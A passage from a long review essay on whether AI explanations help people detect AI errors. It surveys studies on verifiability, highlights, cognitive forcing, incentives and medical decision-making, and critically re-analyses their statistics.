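Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that how accurately it describes the AI's reasoning matters much less. The weights of a large statistical model may accurately describe its reasoning, but nobody can use thousands of numbers to check one decision. A justification that the AI made up afterwards could still be useful if a person can confirm it.

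They compare the mazes to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous search, but checking it only requires looking at each connection once. A highlighted path makes a maze's solution similarly easy to check.

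The form of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps people catch errors. Highlighting, for example, works for some questions but not others. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace, a reader who trusts the encyclopedia can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if an AI rates a film review as positive and highlights a line of praise, the reader can't confirm the rating from that line, because the rest of the review may be negative.

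Most explanations are closer to the film review, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why people can't rely on them to expose errors. An AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so nothing looks amiss. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and then a careful person may reject the answer or, at best, has to do the task from scratch. There are exceptions. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark on the scan outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. For some tasks, though, no explanation could be conclusive. For example, nobody can verify at a bail hearing that a defendant will reoffend.

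Even a poor AI can help people who can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly alone and has help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise when the AI is right, they accept those answers and work out the rest themselves. This raises their accuracy to 82% (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%).

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and judged whether each explanation let people verify the answer. They decided that it did in five: quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia, the mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people discussed with a language model. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations.

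The split looks almost too neat, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they drew it. An independent measure of verifiability would make the claim much stronger. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes one for language models, based on whether the reasons a model gives help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Verifiability also can't be enough on its own. The highlights in the abandoned Wikipedia studies were much like the one for Einstein's birthplace, but they seem to have made little difference to people who could find the answer almost as fast without them.

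Fok and Weld also made a testable prediction about a maze with three exits, where the task is to say which exit has the shortest path. If an AI names an exit and highlights only its path, they predict that the explanation won't help, because a person can confirm that the path is legal but not that it is the shortest. If the AI highlights the shortest path to each exit, they predict that it will help. The experiment would be inexpensive to run, and it would distinguish the effect of verifying an answer from the effect of finding nothing wrong with it.

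### When the person does not know the answer

An experiment at LMU Munich suggests that explanations are not most useful for hard tasks in fields such as medicine, even though they helped most with hard tasks in the mazes. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. The AI was a simple word-based classifier. About half of the participants saw only its answer, and the others also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

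Difficulty here meant ambiguity rather than effort. All of the biographies were short, but some could plausibly fit more than one profession. The researchers first had participants label some biographies without the AI, then scored each one's difficulty by how much their answers varied, from 0 if everyone chose the same profession to 1 if the answers were spread evenly over all five.

One easy biography described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had begun her career at an elementary school. The AI labeled her a professor. One of the hardest biographies described a movement therapist who helped children with learning difficulties. The AI labeled the therapist a psychologist, but the correct label was teacher.

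The researchers published their estimates as log-odds together with a baseline, so it is possible to convert them into percentages. These are the shares of people who chose the AI's wrong answer:

| Difficulty | Without the AI | With the AI's answer | With the answer and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8 biographies) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3 biographies) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

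Highlights undid roughly half the harm caused by the AI's wrong answer on the easy biographies, but didn't help on the hard ones. Across all 14 biographies, the effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty (*p* = 0.039). Within each row, though, the difference between the two groups with the AI could be due to chance. There were also only three biographies at each end of the difficulty range, so a different selection might have given a different pattern.

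Another problem with the hard cases is that the high figures in the bottom row overstate how much the AI misled people. Half of those who worked without the AI also chose its answer on the hard biographies. One of these biographies describes a woman who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI answered "professor", but the dataset's label was "psychologist", so accepting the AI's answer counted as an error even though it was hardly careless.

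The inequality accounts for both this result and the maze result, where highlights clearly helped on hard tasks. A larger maze takes more effort to check without an explanation, but a person who follows the highlighted path can still be certain whether it is legal, so *d* stays close to 1 with an explanation. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but ambiguity lowers *d* because a reader who isn't sure of the right answer has nothing to compare the AI's answer with, and highlighted words can't raise it again.

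Zhang, Buchner and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, although they had expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies and to increase overreliance on hard ones. They suggest that this kind of explanation suits large numbers of simple decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation, where a supervisor knows the right answer on sight but needs help noticing when the AI has missed it. A doctor facing an uncertain diagnosis doesn't know the right answer on sight.

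### Faster checking is not always better checking

No one seems to have directly replicated the maze experiments. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test the idea behind them using language models instead of simulated or simple classifiers, but not all support it.

The most favourable result comes from mathematics problems. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) compared ways of laying out a model's step-by-step solution. People who read the steps as ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors. Interactive layouts raised this to between 80.6% and 85.6%, and a version that drew the reasoning as a graph did best. As with highlighted paths instead of written lists in the mazes, a change in presentation made the same kind of reasoning easier to follow, and people found more mistakes. In both tasks, a person can check the steps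 one at a time.

*HoT* (2025) tested a different aid, which highlights facts in the question and the places where the model's reasoning uses them. 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes for each. With highlights, they took about 47 seconds on average, nearly 25% less than without, and recognised 84% of the correct answers, up from 79%. But they were worse at spotting incorrect answers than without highlights, and recognised only 55% of them.

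Highlights made checking easier, but overreliance went up. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the cost-benefit account, in which easier checking means people catch more errors. It fits the inequality if highlights also lowered *d* or *q*. They may have led students to confirm that the facts matched but skip the reasoning in between, or they may have made the answer look better supported. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

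People can also use an aid instead of checking the answer themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing how unsure a language model was about its answer. Marking uncertainty in the relations within an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less. They didn't agree with the AI more often, but they said they relied on it more, including on its uncertainty markings. Marking uncertainty word by word increased agreement with the AI.

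An explanation's content seems to matter at least as much as how fast people can read it. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), written explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they contributed to the AI's verdict or its uncertainty. People who saw these explanations accepted no more wrong advice than people who saw none, though the explanations did not reduce overreliance either. The thesis contrasts this with earlier studies in which fluent summaries led people to false conclusions, and suggests that the focus on evidence may have helped readers notice inconsistencies.

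*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. People had to decide whether an AI's answers about a document were correct. Some had only the full document, some also had passages retrieved from it by a search tool, and some had an explanation written by a language model. Passages and explanations both saved time, but explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Passages balanced speed and accuracy well on simple questions. For more complex questions, the researchers suggest that people may be more accurate if they consult the whole document, though it takes longer.

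## Why do wrong explanations persuade, and does making people think first help?

The cost-benefit account explains why people might ignore an explanation that is hard to check, but not why, in several experiments with prediction models, explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Something about the explanations must have persuaded them.

Researchers have proposed four mechanisms by which wrong explanations persuade people. Each would change a different term in the condition for checking to be worth the effort, *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

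| Mechanism | What changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of competence | An AI that gives reasons seems more capable, so *q*, the perceived chance of an error, falls | Even an empty explanation raises acceptance |
| Anchoring | People start from the AI's answer and move too little from it, so *d*, the chance of finding an error, falls | Explanations do less harm if people answer before seeing the advice |
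| Responsibility | The outcome feels partly like the AI's doing, so *L*, the loss people feel from a mistake, falls | People with explanations feel less responsible, and people who feel less responsible accept more wrong advice |
| Saving effort | Nothing, if *c*, the cost of checking, stays high | Better pay or easier checking reduces overreliance, and a hard-to-check explanation makes no difference |

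These mechanisms can work together, and their predictions overlap. For example, deciding before seeing the AI's answer should weaken anchoring. It should also help if people rely too much on the AI because checking it takes effort, since someone who has already done the task can compare the two answers with little extra effort.

### Do empty explanations persuade people?

In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library copy machine to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty reasons from software have the same effect.

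Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who in the story wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw "placebic" explanations, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The other ten saw real explanations, which described the calculation and gave the app's certainty.

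Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. People given empty explanations and people given real ones also gave similar trust ratings, mostly higher than those of people given no explanation.

This looks like good evidence that any explanation will do, but it is weak for two reasons. With groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap as large as four against none about 9% of the time. And the placebic explanations were not quite empty. One of them told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have been responding to this promise. (It isn't clear that they chose badly, either. The mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her results too much.)

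Lai and Tan's random highlights, which also raised acceptance of the AI's answers, are better evidence for the competence account. But other results count against that account. In the maze studies, hard-to-follow written lists of moves did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. They gave some people "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its answer. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any.

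Poor explanations can also make an AI seem worse than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found in an image-classification experiment that people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. This result concerns people's opinion of the system rather than how often they followed it, but we would expect the opposite if the mere presence of an explanation were enough to make an AI seem competent.

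So the simplest version of the competence account is probably wrong. A weaker version, in which sensible-looking explanations raise people's opinion of the AI, fits most of these results, but not those of Spillner and colleagues.

### Do explanations shift trust and responsibility?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to measure two of the mechanisms directly. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. About half also saw a feature-based explanation. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that the AI was right only half the time. Participants got no feedback.

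Over the twelve cars, the average participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so taking the AI's advice made people less accurate overall.

After the task, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who had seen explanations rated the reasoning as clearer. People who found the reasoning clearer tended to rate the AI as more competent and more responsible, and people who rated it higher on either measure had switched to wrong answers more often. When the researchers adjusted for the competence and responsibility ratings, people who found the reasoning clearer had switched to wrong answers less often. The researchers conclude that explanations help people notice errors, but also lead people to accept errors by raising trust in the AI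 and shifting responsibility to it.

The data support this less well than the conclusion suggests. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, and these had little effect. Their correlation was 0.10 with perceived competence, 0.10 with the AI's perceived responsibility, and 0.11 with switches to wrong answers. None of these is statistically significant, which in a sample of 200 takes a correlation of about 0.14. The effect on switching amounts to about 0.3 extra switches to wrong answers per person.

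The stronger links are between people's ratings and their earlier behaviour, and the causation could run in either direction. Someone who had gone along with the AI might later rate it as competent to justify that choice. The questionnaire also asked whether the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)", and someone who had adopted several of its answers could agree without feeling any less responsible. The evidence for a protective effect of clear reasoning is also weak. Ratings of clarity and competence were so closely related (a correlation of 0.77) that their separate effects are hard to estimate, and before the adjustment, people who found the reasoning clear had switched to wrong answers slightly more often.

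### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept advice because they don't stop to think, a designer could make them stop. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They tested three designs on the task of replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal:

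- People chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their choice.
- People saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds, while a message said that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion and explanation appeared.

The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Some people worked without an AI. The analysis covers 199 crowd workers, each of whom used two designs and judged twelve meals with each. The simulated AI was wrong about three of the twelve meals, failing to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggesting a replacement for the one with the second most.

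| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion about what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

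Making people think first reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but they still did much worse on the AI's errors than people who had no AI. The accuracy of those made to think first did not change significantly over all meals. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the result as a fall in reliance on both wrong and right advice, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether reliance on right advice fell. The 72% and 67% in the table were worked back from the averages, and a five-point difference could be due to chance.

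With forcing, people seem to have been somewhat selective about which of the AI's suggestions they rejected, not just to have rejected more of them. If they had simply worked alone on a larger share of the meals, chosen at random, they would have had to do so on nearly half to raise their score on the AI's errors from 8% to 27%. Their score when the AI was right would then have dropped to about 57%, but it dropped only to about 67%.

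The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Choosing an answer first should weaken an anchor more reliably than waiting does, so a difference between those two designs could have helped separate the mechanisms. But even clear evidence that they work equally well would not rule out anchoring, because people who wait 30 seconds may use the time to form their own answer.

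#### Do people accept being made to think?

The paper's abstract reports that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This claim is based on correlations. People did better on the AI's errors when they trusted and liked the system less and found the task harder. But average ratings differed little between the ordinary designs and forcing. On a five-point scale, trust was 3.9 versus 3.7 and willingness to use the system often was 3.8 versus 3.6, and neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The correlation with trust could also arise because people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

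Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing mostly benefited people who scored high on this trait, which is true for the complete task of choosing both ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups by similar amounts in picking the right ingredient to remove. Low scorers improved from 9% to 26% and high scorers from 8% to 29%. Only the high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

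Forcing people to think first doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking).

### Do people take in the explanations they see?

Making people think first might work by getting them to examine the AI's reasons or to rely more on what they already know. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) offer a way to tell which, because a person who has thought about an explanation should learn something from it.

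Their participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of some nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question turned on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. Three questions tested each fact: one before any help, one with help, and one afterwards. The researchers measured learning as the improvement from the first question to the last, as a share of the improvement possible:

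learning = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

If someone got worse, the researchers divided the change by that person's earlier score instead. Each participant also answered some questions without the AI and learned only whether they were right. On other questions, they received the same kind of explanation as feedback after answering.

| Experiment | Help from the AI | Learning with the AI | Learning with right/wrong feedback only | Learning with an explanation as feedback |
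|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Recommendation and explanation together | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2 (268 people) | Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 3 (221 people) | Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

In all three experiments, people gave better answers when they had the AI's help. But when the help included a recommendation, they learned no more from the explanation than from hearing "correct" or "not quite". When people got only the fact and had to work out the answer themselves, they learned about as much as from an explanation given after they had answered. A replication of the third experiment gave the same result.

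In the second experiment, answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not lead people to learn from the explanations, although it had reduced overreliance in the earlier meal study. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who answer first may think harder about what they already know and become more willing to follow their own judgement, without combining it with the AI's information. That would also explain the selectivity in the earlier study, since people could have kept their own answers when they felt sure of them and taken the AI's when they didn't.

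The experiments are limited as evidence about overreliance. The simulated AI was always right, so participants had no errors to catch, and the results don't show what would happen if an explanation without a recommendation contained a false fact. The layout also differed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the other two. People may also learn more from feedback than from advice simply because they pay more attention to feedback.

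Ready answers may also hinder learning. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let people ask an AI for help with logical reasoning problems. Heavy users did worse than matched peers, while light users did about as well as matched peers who used no AI. Because people chose how much help to take, the heavy users may have differed in ways the matching didn't account for.

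### Does money make people more careful?

If people accept wrong advice to save effort, paying them for correct answers should help, as it did in the mazes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this for language-model advice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They varied whether people had access to advice, not whether it came with an explanation, so their results bear on why people defer to an AI at all.

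Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, though newer models answered many of them correctly. In three of the experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

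These results come from the third study, in which 843 participants got a reminder of the payments at every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

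Payments made people ask the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and made those with access to it more accurate. But they still did far worse than people without the AI. At 10 cents an answer, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without it. In the last study, where the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, payments also raised accuracy, from 7% to 14%, compared with 27% for people without the AI.

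So people can resist wrong advice when they have a reason to, which supports the effort account. The deference that remained doesn't show that they were unable to resist, because they had little reason to suspect that the model was so bad at these particular questions. In the second study, participants without payments rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. When someone thinks an answer is very likely to be right, *q* in the inequality is close to zero, so even a large bonus, which raises *L*, gives them little reason to doubt it.

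### Which mechanisms does the evidence favour?

The best-supported reason people accept wrong explanations is that it saves them the effort of checking. When researchers randomly varied what people gained from being right, overreliance changed as this account predicts. But saving effort can only account for errors that people would have missed even without an explanation. For an explanation to cause more overreliance than a recommendation alone, it must also make the answer seem more likely to be right or make its flaws harder to see.

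Wrong explanations could persuade people by making the AI seem competent or by anchoring them more strongly to its answer, and the experiments so far can't separate the two. Random highlights persuaded people to follow the AI, which favours competence. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula did no detectable harm when people had set their own price first, which favours anchoring. But those people could also reject a bad estimate with little extra effort, which may explain the result instead. An experiment could test both accounts by giving real or empty explanations to people who either have or haven't answered first. If explanations work as a sign of competence, empty ones should still raise acceptance among people who have already answered, whereas explanations should have much less effect on those people if they work by strengthening an anchor.

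There is weaker evidence that explanations persuade people by making them feel less responsible. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy. This suggests that feeling responsible makes people more careful, but it doesn't show whether explanations reduce that feeling. Matschak and colleagues found no clear sign that they do.

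## Do explanations mislead doctors as well as lay people?

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers, who had no special knowledge for checking an AI's answer. Doctors have years of training, which should raise *d*, the chance of finding an error, in the inequality for when checking is worth the effort. Their mistakes can also harm patients, which should raise *L*, the loss from missing an error. Experiments in medicine test whether these differences are enough to prevent overreliance. They have to separate the harm done by a wrong recommendation, which can mislead a doctor by itself, from any further harm done by the explanation.

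### Medical students advised by a language model

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 15 clinical cases to 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years in Wuhan, which produced 3,855 decisions. For each case, students assigned probabilities to five possible answers, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, and then assigned probabilities again. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw a written explanation. Students earned more when they put more probability on the right answer, and their accuracy also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

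Accuracy here means the probability that students gave the right answer after seeing the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (11 of 15 cases) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong (4 of 15 cases) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| All cases (calculated) | 67.9% | 71.2% | +3.3 |

The last row follows from the accuracy formula, since 11/15 × 6.3 − 4/15 × 4.9 = 3.3. Explanations raised students' average accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, they reduced students' already small chance of answering correctly by a third.

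A student who gave full weight to the AI's answer would score 100% when it was right, 0% when it was wrong, and 73% overall. Explanations moved students' scores halfway towards 100% when the AI was right and a third of the way towards 0% when it was wrong. Students therefore showed some judgement about which explanations to believe, but much of the gain came from copying the AI more closely. Even with explanations, they scored slightly less overall than if they had always copied it.

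An undated version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, is probably an earlier draft. It reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 points when it was wrong. It also reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but its own figures give only 1.9. The December 2025 version is better to use because its figures are consistent.

In the experiments with prediction models, explanations did no clear harm when people had already given their own answer. These students had also answered first, but explanations still made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A written argument may be more likely than a formula or a bar chart to change someone's answer. However, the result for wrong advice appears to rest on only four AI errors, because the totals are consistent with every student seeing the same 15 cases. Other errors might have been easier to spot.

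*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

#### Did showing the AI's uncertainty help?

Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommended answer and others a set of probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another. They expected probabilities to make students more cautious about advice that came with an explanation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy from 18.2% to 11.6% among students who saw probabilities, and from 10.4% to 7.3% among those who saw a single answer.

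The researchers conclude that probabilities make the harm from explanations worse, but the two falls, of 6.6 and 3.1 points, are uncertain enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, students did better without an explanation in both formats, and best when they saw probabilities alone.

### How accurate did students take the AI to be?

The researchers also estimated how much faith students put in the AI from how far they changed their minds. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, says how far someone should move towards an answer if they know the AI's accuracy. Let *μ* be that accuracy, and suppose that a wrong AI is equally likely to name any of the four wrong answers. Then

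odds after advice = odds before advice × 4*μ* ÷ (1 − *μ*).

The odds are the probability that the recommended answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. With an accuracy of 73%, the advice should multiply the odds by about 10.8. A student who gave an answer a 30% chance should then raise it to 82% when the AI recommends it. If the student raises it to 90% instead, we can solve the equation for *μ* and find that they behaved as if the AI were 84% accurate. (The paper's own example, a move from 30% to 85%, implies an accuracy of 77% by this rule and not the 85% it states.)

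| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy implied by students' changes, without explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy implied by students' changes, with explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| The AI's true accuracy | 73% | 73% |

The paper's headline claim is that students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was (88.2% versus 73%), but this applies only to cases where the AI was right. Students also treated correct advice as 10.9 points too accurate when it came without an explanation, so most of the excess was not due to explanations. Explanations added about four points when the AI was right and three when it was wrong.

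These estimates depend on assumptions that may exaggerate students' faith in the AI. A student who moves to 100% counts as believing that the AI never makes mistakes, even if they only rounded up from 97%. The rule also assumes that explanations contain no information. If an explanation reminds a student of a real fact about a drug, the student has good reason to move further than the AI's accuracy alone would justify. The increase for wrong advice is harder to justify this way, because those explanations supported wrong answers.

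Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because they increased movement towards the AI's answer by 7.7 points when it was wrong and by 2.3 points when it was right. But students had often given the right answer a high probability before they saw the AI recommend it, so they had less room to move. The accuracy figures are better evidence that explanations did harm.

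### Which students lost most?

When students whose first answer was right then received wrong advice, they gave the right answer an average probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one, a difference of 14.4 points. When students whose first answer was wrong received right advice, explanations raised their accuracy by 13.9 points, from 74.6% to 88.4%.

The researchers then split students at the midpoint on competence (whether their first answers were right) and on confidence (how much they concentrated their probability on a few answers).

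| First answers | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.3 |
| More accurate, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less accurate, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The competent but unsure students, whom the paper calls "humble experts", lost most and were the only group that explanations left worse off on average. An unsure person with a good answer may be easy to talk out of it. But when the researchers tested directly, the effect of explaining wrong advice did not differ significantly by competence or confidence, so the ranking of the four groups is uncertain.

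Khanna and colleagues nevertheless propose giving explanations only to less competent doctors, and value this policy at $2.59 billion a year. But their inputs are a gain of 4.7 percentage points, 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and $11,000 per error, which multiply to about $259 billion, a hundred times the published figure. The experiment covered only 15 cases, so neither figure is a sound guide to policy.

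### Was it the advice or the explanation that did the harm?

An earlier experiment with practising clinicians is often cited as evidence against explanations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers scored the accuracy of each choice using ratings from five specialists in psychiatric drugs, who had judged each option a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1).

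Each clinician made 17 choices. In five of them, the patient's description came with no recommendation at all, and these supplied the baseline score of 0.357. In the other 12, clinicians saw a simulated AI's recommendation, which was right eight times and wrong four times. The recommendation came with one of three kinds of explanation or none:

- A placebo explanation said only that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes.
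- A feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction.
- A rule-based explanation gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

| | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based explanation | 0.397 | 0.262 |
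| Rule-based explanation | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| *No recommendation (baseline)* | *0.357* | *0.357* |

Wrong advice with a feature-based explanation lowered the score significantly, from 0.357 at baseline to 0.262. Wrong advice with other kinds of explanation did not lower it significantly. The baseline included neither advice nor an explanation, so this comparison measures the combined effect of both and can't show whether the explanation itself misled the clinicians.

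The effect of the explanation is the difference between 0.262 and the 0.298 that clinicians scored when the wrong advice came unexplained. Wrong advice without an explanation produced about three-fifths of the fall from the baseline. The remaining 0.036 could easily be due to chance, because the plausible ranges for the two scores mostly overlap. All the wrong advice taken together lowered the score significantly, to 0.299, so the experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but it is weak evidence that explanations add to the harm.

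When the advice was wrong, clinicians did no worse with the placebo explanation than with no explanation, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI seem competent. The rule-based explanation had the highest score of the four, possibly because rules gave clinicians something to check a drug against, but this difference could also be due to chance.

The clinicians' larger problem was ignoring good advice. The AI alone would have scored 0.667, but clinicians with its help scored 0.356, almost the same as without it. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not familiar with it at all. Jacobs and colleagues labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians had no chance to learn that the advice was usually good.

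### Specialists who were no more influenced by explained advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) directly compared explained and unexplained advice. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors saw 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for each case. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a feature-based explanation.

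The researchers measured how far each kind of information shifted doses from those of doctors who had none.

| | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in blood-pressure drug (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation did not increase its influence. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The AI's doses may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. The explanations were basic, and doctors who had to make many tiring decisions may have settled on a quick rule for whether to use them. Some doctors also commented that the factors the AI listed made no physiological sense. (A match with the doctor's own reasoning seems to matter only a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances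 trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs, with a correlation of 0.09.)

This result doesn't show that the doctors avoided overreliance, because sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose and the researchers could not tell which suggestions were wrong. Doctors could have shifted their doses by the same average amount with and without explanations while following different suggestions. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed explained advice no more closely than other doctors, which is a reason to distrust questionnaires.

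A study of neurosurgeons found a similar result on a task with right answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlights on the scan. The gain from adding highlights was not significant.

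Explanations did not mislead these specialists on average, but they should also help when the AI is wrong for a visible reason, as in Fok and Weld's example of a lung-cancer diagnosis with a highlight outside the lung. Jabbour and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2023 experiment in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to the University of Michigan, clinicians became much less accurate when they used biased models. The explanations highlighted the irrelevant information behind the bias, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians regain accuracy. So a trained person may not notice a visible flaw in an explanation, or may not know what it implies.

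### Experiments in which explanations helped doctors

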